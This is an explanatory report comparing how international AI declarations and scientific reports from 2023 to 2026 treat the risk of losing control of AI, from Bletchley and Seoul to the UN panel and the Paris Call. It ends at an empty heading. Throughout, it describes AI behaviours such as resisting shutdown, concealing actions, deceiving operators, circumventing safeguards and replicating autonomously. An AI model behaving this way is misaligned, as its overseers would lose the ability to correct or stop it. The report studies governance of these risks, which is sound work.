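# How International AI Declarations and Reports Have Treated the Risk of Losing Control of AI, 2023 to 2026

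## What loss of control means and how to read a declaration

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Since 2023, governments, UN bodies and groups of scientists have issued more than a dozen texts on the risks of advanced AI, and these texts treat loss of control very differently. In February 2026, about 90 governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains nothing about it. In November 2026, a much smaller group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which lists loss of control among the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Neither text is legally binding, so the difference between them lies in their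 wording and in who was willing to sign.

### The definition

The definition above comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel announced the definition on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, along with a brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one.

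Each verb in the definition covers a different failure. People fail to direct a system when they cannot get it to work on the task they intend, fail to constrain it when they cannot keep it away from data and machines it should not access, and fail to stop it when they cannot switch it off. "Reliably" matters as much as the verbs, because an operator whose shutdown command works nine times in ten does not have reliable control.

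The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes close to this wording. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper on systems safety, quotes the code as referring to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit, uses a narrower definition. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

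These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose an AI agent ignores its operators for a weekend, until engineers cut the power on Monday. That would be a loss of control under the UN panel's definition but not under the Safety Report's, because the engineers regained control with little difficulty. Two experts who agree on the facts could therefore give a minister opposite answers about whether loss of control has ever happened.

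Loss of control has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the wordings used in research papers, draft laws and expert statements. Some writers think the danger starts only with machines more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Writers also differ on whether they refer to control or oversight, and on whether humans could ever recover. The playbook proposes sorting events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. The lowest category, "deviation", is harmful but fairly easy to contain. Next is "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and hard to contain, and the highest is "strict" loss of control, which means outcomes such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues worry that if the term stays vague, officials could raise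 the alarm over trivial events and then miss the early signs of a serious one.

The UN panel's wording is the better standard for comparing diplomatic texts. It is recent, it comes from a body that the General Assembly appointed, and its threshold is low enough to include texts whose drafters worried about control failing but did not predict a catastrophe.

### Active and passive loss

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight.

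Active loss of control usually starts with misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Such a system might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown, because correction would interfere with its goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control also requires a system able to undermine control and someone who deploys it with the access and permissions to do damage. Words like "resist" and "conceal" describe observable behaviour and imply nothing about whether the system has a mind.

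In passive loss of control, people become unable to take back decisions they have handed to an AI system, even though the system never disobeys them. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI system set tax rates, at first with a committee checking each proposal. The proposals are good, so the committee meets less often. Neighbouring countries also let AI set their taxes and adjust them hourly, faster than any committee could. After fifteen years, the officials who understood the old method have retired, and the ministry could not go back to setting rates itself even if it wanted to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies the pressures in this example, competition and strong trust in the system's decisions, in its summary of passive loss.

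Researchers have paid far more attention to active loss. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to it and discuss part of the passive kind elsewhere, under risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is narrower still, covering only active loss that no human intended. A reader who looks only for active loss will therefore miss warnings that societies may come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot reverse course. These are also warnings about loss of control, even when they appear under another heading.

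### Misuse, malfunction and weapons

Misuse, unlike loss of control, is harm that a person or state causes on purpose with an AI system. A criminal who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails is misusing it, but the chatbot is still under control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, made this distinction when the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. He warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Paris Call makes the same distinction. The copy on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists "dangerous misuse" separately from "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

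The line between misuse and loss of control blurs when misuse leads to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it.

Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control because the Safety Report classifies both as malfunctions. It covers reliability failures in their own chapter, with examples such as invented legal precedents, buggy code and bad medical advice. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. These failures can hurt people badly, but a doctor can overrule the answer and a hospital can stop using the model. In a loss of control, the correction itself fails. Some definitions don't make this distinction. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 US Senate bill whose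 definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that would include a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short.

Diplomats have also used the phrase "human control" for years about a different problem, the control of weapons. Governments have been negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons in a UN group of governmental experts. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the group gave particular attention in its 2025 meetings to the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and the states still had no agreed definition of the weapons themselves. They are debating how much of the decision to use force a commander may hand to a machine, a question that can arise even when a weapon works exactly as designed. Like passive loss, this involves delegation, but the commander can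 normally take the decision back. The UN scientific panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, so its definition did not have to cover weapons.

"Loss of control" also has older technical meanings. Stix and colleagues found it used for an aircraft leaving its flight path, a skidding car and a missing radioactive source, so searching official documents for the phrase will turn up many results unrelated to AI.

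### How the documents come into being

In this report, a declaration is a text that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them. Parliaments do not ratify it, and courts do not enforce it. The government hosting a summit drafts the text, delegations negotiate changes, and each government then decides whether to endorse it.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft of the New Delhi Declaration that the Council's secretariat circulated to member states' delegates on 10 February 2026, eight days before the summit opened. Its cover note describes the text as "revised", so at least one version came before it. The draft left the number of countries blank and had the letters A, B and C at the bottom in place of the endorsers' names. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in this short text. Its seven thematic headings match the seven pillars of the final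 declaration as the Free Press Journal reported them. Fortune (2026) reported that the final text came out late on a Saturday, when most people had expected it on the Friday.

Any government can refuse to endorse a declaration, so a host who wants many endorsers has a reason to cut any sentence a government objects to. This also makes the list of endorsers part of the evidence, and lists change. Fortune counted 88 endorsers in New Delhi, while *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian public information portal Vikaspedia, gives 91. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments behind the Paris Call, while the Dutch website listed nine a day later. The wording can also vary between official copies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" in a list of urgent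 priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. Governments can also take part in discussions without endorsing the result. The US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, but the United States did not sign.

Scientific reports differ from declarations mainly in who has the last word. The second Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. More than 30 writers worked on it under Bengio and had full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed drafts. The writers took in comments where they thought it appropriate, and governments had no veto. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on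 AI has similar protection. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

Governments still shape scientific reports by deciding what to ask for. The UN panel is not allowed to cover military AI, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can set out options but not tell states what to do. The Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. If a scientific report doesn't call for action, that may reflect its mandate more than its authors' opinions.

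An open statement has the simplest procedure. A few people write it, and others sign for themselves or for a private organisation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly's 80th session, has more than 300 prominent signatories and the support of more than 90 organisations. Eleven of the signatories are former heads of state and ministers, whose signatures, unlike a serving minister's, could not commit a government. Drafters of open statements can be blunter than diplomats because anyone who disagrees can decline to sign, but the result represents only its signatories. The joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also belong in this group, though the scientists work out the text face to face.

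### Four readings and three questions

Each text gets one of four labels, based on its most explicit passage about losing control of AI. The labeling scheme is this report's own, and no government or scientific body uses it. The example sentences in the table are invented.

| Reading | What the text contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | "Loss of control", or an equivalent term, for a risk from AI itself | "We are concerned about loss of control over frontier AI." |
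| Described | The risk in other words, without the term | "Future systems may ignore their operators' instructions and prove impossible to switch off." |
| Principle only | A demand for human oversight, with no hint that oversight might fail | "AI should remain under human oversight at all times." |
| Silent | None of these | "We will widen access to trustworthy AI for the benefit of all." |

The most important distinction is between "described" and "principle only". A sentence that only calls for human oversight counts as "principle only", even though its drafters may well have had loss of control in mind, because a government can sign it while believing that oversight will always work, or while thinking only of biased hiring software. Sentences about commanders and weapons do not count towards any label. Some phrases are ambiguous. "Control challenges", for example, might mean loss of control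 or poor management, so its reading depends on the surrounding sentences. The label "silent" describes a text and does not criticize its drafters, who may have set out to write about something else.

A label leaves a lot out, so there are three more questions to ask about each text. One is how its drafters hedge the claim, that is, which words or clauses they use to weaken it. "Loss of control is a risk of frontier AI" has no hedge, while "Loss of control may be a potential risk" has two. A government can sign "Experts warn of loss of control" without vouching for what the experts think. Hedging is sometimes accurate rather than evasive, because a scientist who wrote about this subject without hedges would overstate the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human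 Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no estimate of its probability or timing.

The subject of a sentence about harm also matters, because it shows who or what is presented as the cause. "AI systems may evade oversight" and "Companies may release AI systems that they cannot oversee" could describe the same event, but only the second names a party a regulator could fine. This distinction is important to critics of the UN panel. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the humans who develop and train the models, and traces the same drift through policy definitions since 2019. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel's September brief presents a company's failure of oversight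 as a technical fault in a model. They quote the panel's own caveat that words like "goal" and "seek" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". That answers part of the complaint, since a company can be responsible for an event even when a model is the immediate cause. But a caveat near the start does little for an official who reads only the sentence that gets quoted.

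Declarations also differ in what action, if any, they attach to the risk. "We note the risk of loss of control" requires no action. "We encourage further research into loss of control" is a mild request to others. "We will test frontier models for this risk before their release and publish the results" is a promise that outsiders can later check, although in a declaration it has no legal force.

One more invented sentence shows how the whole scheme works: "Experts warn that advanced AI could lead to a loss of control, and we will continue to discuss the matter." Its label is "named", and it has two hedges, "experts warn" and "could". The cause of the harm is the technology, no developer is mentioned, and the only action is further discussion. A text labelled "described" could easily be stronger than this one if its drafters wrote plainly and committed to tests.

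### The texts in order of date

- **November 2023:** Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom
- **December 2023:** interim report of the UN advisory body (the High-level Advisory Body on AI)
- **March 2024:** UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- **May 2024:** statements of the Seoul summit, and the interim version of the International AI Safety Report
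- **September 2024:** final report of the UN advisory body, and the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted
- **January 2025:** first full International AI Safety Report
- **February 2025:** statement of the Paris summit
- **July 2025:** Shanghai statement of the IDAIS scientists, part of a series that began in 2023
- **August 2025:** General Assembly resolution creating the UN scientific panel
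- **3 February 2026:** second International AI Safety Report
- **February 2026:** New Delhi Declaration
- **1 July 2026:** preliminary report of the UN scientific panel
- **21 September 2026:** the UN scientific panel's brief on AI agents and loss of control
- **23 September 2026:** statements at the UN Security Council's meeting on AI
- **9 November 2026:** Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

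## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, it announced in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it would focus on two risks of frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that covers both risks but uses the phrase "issues of control" instead of "loss of control". The declaration counts as "described" because readers can identify the risk only from the words around that phrase.

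### The sentence on control

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses loss of control in its fourth paragraph, which deals with frontier AI. That paragraph gives two sources of "substantial risks": "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The declaration calls the risks "substantial" but says only that they "may arise". It also describes misuse as "potential", which is oddly cautious because people were already misusing these models. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government had published a week before hosting the summit, cites evidence that AI-generated content was helping disinformation campaigns. It is unclear whether "potential" also applies to the issues of control. If it does, governments agreed only that risks may arise from issues that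 may occur.

"Intentional" and "unintended" separate harm that somebody wants from harm that nobody wants. "Unintended" also avoids blaming developers, since it implies that no company sets out to build a system it cannot control. But a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to reduce human control, a case that the discussion paper takes seriously. That would be a control problem, but because it is intentional, it fits only under misuse.

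"Issues" is the vaguest word in the sentence. An issue of control could be a loss of control, an event after which people can no longer do something they could do before, or it could be a chatbot that keeps answering in the wrong language.

The closing phrase, "alignment with human intent", makes the sentence less vague. A government could otherwise have read "issues of control" as poor management or weak export rules, but the phrase ties those issues to AI systems that do something other than what people wanted. "Relating to" still leaves the connection loose, and "human intent" does not specify whose intent counts when a developer, a user and a government want different things. The United States and China could both accept the phrase without discussing that question.

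The Bletchley Declaration attributes these risks "in part" to the fact that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood" and are therefore hard to predict. If the problem is a lack of knowledge, the natural remedy is research. The Declaration does not state what else causes the risks.

The declaration names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. These match the three topics under "misuse" in the discussion paper, which treats loss of control separately. The declaration gives no example that is mainly about loss of control. Its strongest statement on the subject is that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments therefore agreed that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it, although "unintentional" would also cover an ordinary accident, such as a faulty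 model at a power station.

In these sentences, the governments write that risks arise and that harm stems from capabilities, without naming anyone whose actions might cause either. They mention companies only later, when they give developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They also encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to monitor harmful capabilities and to "prevent misuse and issues of control". The governments themselves promise research, further cooperation and policies suited to "national circumstances". It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether a government had broken any of these promises.

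### From the draft to the final text

A draft of the declaration dated 16 October, seen by Bloomberg, was blunter than the final text. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of it to compare the two.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
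| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The change in the second row matters most. The draft described active loss of control by saying what AI systems might "seek" to do, and the final version replaced this description with a technical term. The final declaration also dropped the word "dangerous" entirely, although the UK government still used it in its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

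The change probably happened within nine days. Officials wanted to finish the wording by 25 October, and the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) lists the "final version of the communiqué" as sent to EU member states on that date. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that all delegations had approved it as a non-binding instrument by the afternoon of 30 October. The summit had not yet begun, so ministers did not negotiate these sentences at Bletchley Park.

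Also on 25 October, the British government published its discussion paper, which no other government had to endorse. The paper contains the deleted clause almost word for word. It reports that some experts are concerned that future systems "will seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", though it adds that "this is contested".

It is unclear who asked for the cut. The EU probably didn't, because Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the agreement to match its own AI legislation, including a focus on losing control of advanced systems. China does not seem to have resisted the topic either. Matt Clifford, who represented Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in the preparations, recalled in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that he was "pushing on an open door" when he travelled to Beijing. His hosts at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, brought up autonomous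 replication, in which AI systems copy themselves without human help. Clifford was surprised at how closely the Chinese list of risks matched the Western one. This is weak evidence about what Chinese negotiators said about the text, because he was describing his own diplomacy and his contacts included companies and academics as well as officials. Perhaps the clause was cut simply because experts disagreed about it, whereas nobody disputes that AI systems should do what people intend.

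The breadth of support was the declaration's main achievement. Besides the United States and China, the endorsers included India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Israel, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the British had planned for two agreements, a global one they expected to be "thin" and a thicker one among Western countries. The thicker one came on the second day, without China, India or Brazil. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed a plan for testing new models before release.

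Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, thought Bletchley had been an easy case because governments only had to agree that a new technology was important. Clifford accepted that this was fair. He thought the agreement, though thin, was valuable because it put language on paper when China felt behind in AI and was willing to talk. Chinese and Western scientists had also issued their own joint statement from Ditchley Park just before the summit. The Bletchley language did prove useful in February 2025, when Transformer's *Leaked* quoted the sentence on issues of control as the standard that a draft for the Paris summit failed to meet.

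### What the hosts published alongside it

The UK government's discussion paper has a section titled "Loss of control". It describes two routes, which correspond to the passive and active kinds.

On the passive route to losing control, the paper points out that organisations were already handing decisions to systems that cause harm, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. It adds that taking back control becomes more expensive as more of the economy depends on AI, and that people might find the process hard to stop even after noticing it. The paper compares this with climate change.

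The active route requires a system that is disposed to take actions that reduce human control and capable enough to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from unintended goals that developers failed to train out. The paper found only early signs of the necessary capabilities in 2023. In one online experiment, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one view, and afterwards they agreed with that view considerably more often. No system could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on computer networks without human help, although AI agents could do some of the necessary tasks. The paper's section on loss of control ends by calling it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent British policy.

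One of the summit's eight roundtables dealt with loss of control. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired it, and her summary appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The participants considered the models of the time fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight, but they found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI "could pose an existential threat" if it were misaligned, misused or badly controlled. They suggested that governments might need tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". They also said that some decisions should never go to an AI system. The UK published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit, not as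 government policy.

The declaration left out most of this. Governments did not endorse the term "loss of control", the passive route, the possibility of an existential threat or the idea of a pause. They also did not endorse off-switches, which scientists at another roundtable wanted to be "non-removable". The declaration also left out the doubts of the many experts who thought loss of control very unlikely, and of the roundtable that was unsure whether it could happen at all. These omissions made the text easier to sign, but less informative than either British document.

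The British hosts got their preferred term, "loss of control", into the official record a day later. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", and ministers repeated this in a written statement to the UK Parliament. A chair's summary needs only the chair's signature, so it is good evidence of what the British heard at the summit but not of what China or India would have signed.

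The summary also records that the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on frontier AI. This became the International AI Safety Report.

### How people received it

Researchers who worked on AI safety mostly approved of the declaration, with reservations about the detail. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* collected comments from academics and others in Britain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called the declaration an important step and found the consensus between countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China "tremendously heartening". He cautioned that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined", a fair criticism, since the text uses the word without explaining it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI catastrophes, a commenter on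 the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* praised the number and importance of the countries that signed and hoped for stronger agreements "with teeth".

Two professors in the same Science Media Centre collection read the declaration in opposite ways. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London was glad that the focus had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought the declaration focused more on distant risks from artificial general intelligence than on deepfakes and biased data, which he considered more urgent. The phrase "issues of control" is vague enough to support either reading.

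The loudest criticism came before the declaration was public. On 30 October, more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak, announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). In the letter, which UNI Global Union reproduced, they objected to a "closed-door event" that was too concerned with "remote 'existential risks'" while millions of people felt the harms of AI "in the here and now". Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress gave the example of AI systems that already influence hiring and firing, according to the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. In Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a tool against benefit fraud, the sort of use that tends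 to hurt marginalised people.

Some critics also distrusted the companies' motives. The letter noted that the corporations building frontier systems were themselves seeking to shape the rules. Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers benefit from mystifying non-specialists.

The UK government had already answered part of this in its introduction to the summit, where it explained that misinformation, bias and mass automation were serious but should be addressed in existing forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through national policy. Sunak argued for looking further ahead because the possible harm was so large. Computer Weekly reported that he did not think people needed to lose sleep over existential risks, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious"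 if they came about. The declaration also mentions AI in housing, employment and justice, and its endorsers call fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias "critically important".

These answers address the charge that the British ignored present harms, but not the complaint about who attended. The hosts planned for only around 100 participants, and a workshop the month before will not satisfy a union that wants to take part in the summit itself. The UK government's summary of the summit adds that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are "not mutually exclusive". Governments can pursue both, but the two compete to some extent for space on a two-day agenda and for a minister's time.

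Neither side showed whether attention to future risks had slowed work on present ones. One comment suggests that this attention did not lead to legislation on future risks. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Ana Valdivia observed that Sunak thought it premature to legislate on AI even after the discussions of misuse and loss of control.

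Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI rejected the choice between present harms and long-term risks. He told the Science Media Centre that today's harms are a preview of the long-term risks, because in both cases an AI system does something people did not want. The UK government's discussion paper similarly describes discriminatory bias as a kind of alignment problem, because a biased model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This argument covers a hiring tool that rejects women by accident, but not one that rejects union members at the employer's request, because that tool is aligned with its user's intent.

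## The Seoul statements of May 2024

Six months after Bletchley, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted a smaller summit, partly online and partly in Seoul. It produced three texts on 21 and 22 May 2024, one from heads of government, one from ministers and one from AI companies. Only the ministers wrote about AI systems escaping human control, and they were more concrete than the Bletchley governments had been. The companies made the firmest promise, to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough, but did not mention loss of control.

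| Text | Endorsers | Reading | Closest words | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Silent | "human-centric AI" | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Silent | "severe risks" | Publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, stop |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Described | "evade human oversight" | Work on identifying risk thresholds |

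The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both government texts. The leaders' text refers to the risks of AI several times without giving an example. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. Innovation and inclusivity were new to the summit series, and in *The AI Seoul Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that they diluted the series. The leaders' most practical step was to support, in an annex, a network of government institutes for testing AI.

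### Evading human oversight

Under the heading "Safety", the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a frontier system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight".

A system's propensities are what it tends to do, as opposed to what it is capable of doing. The ministers mention only capability in the statement's previous paragraph, on chemical and biological weapons, presumably because a person supplies the intention to build a weapon. Here they also include the system's own tendencies. Unlike Bletchley's "issues of control", the Seoul wording describes behaviour that a tester could look for.

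By writing "or", the ministers also accepted that either capability or disposition could pose a severe risk, whereas the UK's discussion paper for Bletchley had treated both as necessary for active loss of control. The ministers' wording would cover a model that could evade its supervisors but has never tried, as well as one that keeps trying and failing.

The ministers listed three forms of evasion. The first is "safeguard circumvention", in which a system gets round limits that people have placed on it. The second is "manipulation and deception", which would include giving operators a false account of finished work. The third is "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies or changes itself "without explicit human approval or permission". That condition excludes the many copies of their models that companies run on purpose. It also seems to exclude cases where a criminal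 orders a system to spread, because a human has approved and the ministers did not specify whose approval counts. The word "including" before the list leaves room for other forms, but all three examples are active loss of control, and the passage does not cover the passive kind.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, endorsed a clause similar to one dropped from the Bletchley draft seven months earlier. The Seoul version omits the draft's word "seek", so governments could endorse it without agreeing on whether a machine can seek anything.

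The ministers also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to "identify thresholds" at which the risk from a frontier system would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes thresholds as predefined points at which additional mitigations are required. A threshold for evading oversight might require a developer to add safeguards once a model hides its errors from supervisors in more than a set share of tests. Thresholds are more useful to outsiders than Bletchley's general promises because outsiders can ask whether a threshold exists and whether a model has crossed it.

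### What weakens the passage

The ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability or propensity to evade human oversight, and they were considering systems "without appropriate mitigations". They hedged in the same way about chemical and biological weapons, so the hedging doesn't show that they thought evasion was the less likely danger.

On weapons, the ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution. They cited no treaty on AI systems that evade oversight, but noted the importance of "gathering further empirical data" on highly agentic systems. It was reasonable to want more data in May 2024, when there was little evidence. The sentence that calls for data also acknowledges "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems, so the ministers did not make action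 wait for the evidence.

The ministers' example of a safeguard is odd, though, because "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" is exactly what the system in question evades. There is also a gap in coverage, because the ministers recognised a role in setting up frameworks for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The passage on thresholds has no such limit.

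The promise on thresholds is the most heavily hedged. Ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. A government could have kept this promise just by taking part in a few discussions. The British hosts made it sound firmer. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the day the summit ended, said countries had agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds". In a statement to the House of Commons, reproduced by Streetguide, a minister went further and said countries had agreed to "set thresholds". The ministers in Seoul had written "identify", and had not described the thresholds as shared.

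### Who endorsed the texts, and the absence of China

The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries and the EU also backed the ministerial statement, as did 17 other countries: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

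China is on neither list. CSIS notes that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which explains its absence from the leaders' declaration but not from the ministerial statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions, and all of them except China adopted the statement. Nine countries it does not name also adopted the statement.

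The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* contradicts this, reporting that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". The foundation is probably wrong about the ministerial statement, because the British, Japanese and Australian lists match and leave China out. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign the companies' commitments, which may have caused the confusion.

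Neither the British nor the Japanese government explained China's absence from the list of signatories. The UK Government reported only that Chinese officials, academics and companies had attended in person, that China had engaged in the discussions on AI safety, and that the hosts looked forward to continued engagement. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, China did not rule out taking part in future, and it endorsed the Paris summit statement in February 2025.

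Why China did not endorse the ministers' statement is a matter of guesswork. Beijing may have been unwilling because the ministers presented the statement as building on priorities discussed at the first day's meeting, to which China was not invited. An objection to the passage on evading oversight seems less likely. Chinese hosts had raised autonomous replication with the British envoy in 2023, and in March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists had agreed in Beijing on red lines that cover replication and deception. But this is weak evidence, since scientists do not negotiate for their government. Brazil, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is missing from the Seoul list too.

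### What the companies promised

The 16 companies that signed on 21 May included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI, Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets out the procedure. A company assesses a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It also describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if it fails. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each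 company was to publish all this as a safety framework before the summit in France.

"Intolerable" is a stronger word than the ministers' "severe", because a company may think a severe risk is worth taking, but by calling a risk intolerable it says in advance that it will not take it. But each company decides what it finds intolerable, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own model is below that threshold. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", including the promise to stop, provided that they explain the changes in public.

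The commitments do not specify which severe risks a framework must cover, so a company could follow the text with a framework that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also addressed risks such as model autonomy and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025).

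### What became of the thresholds

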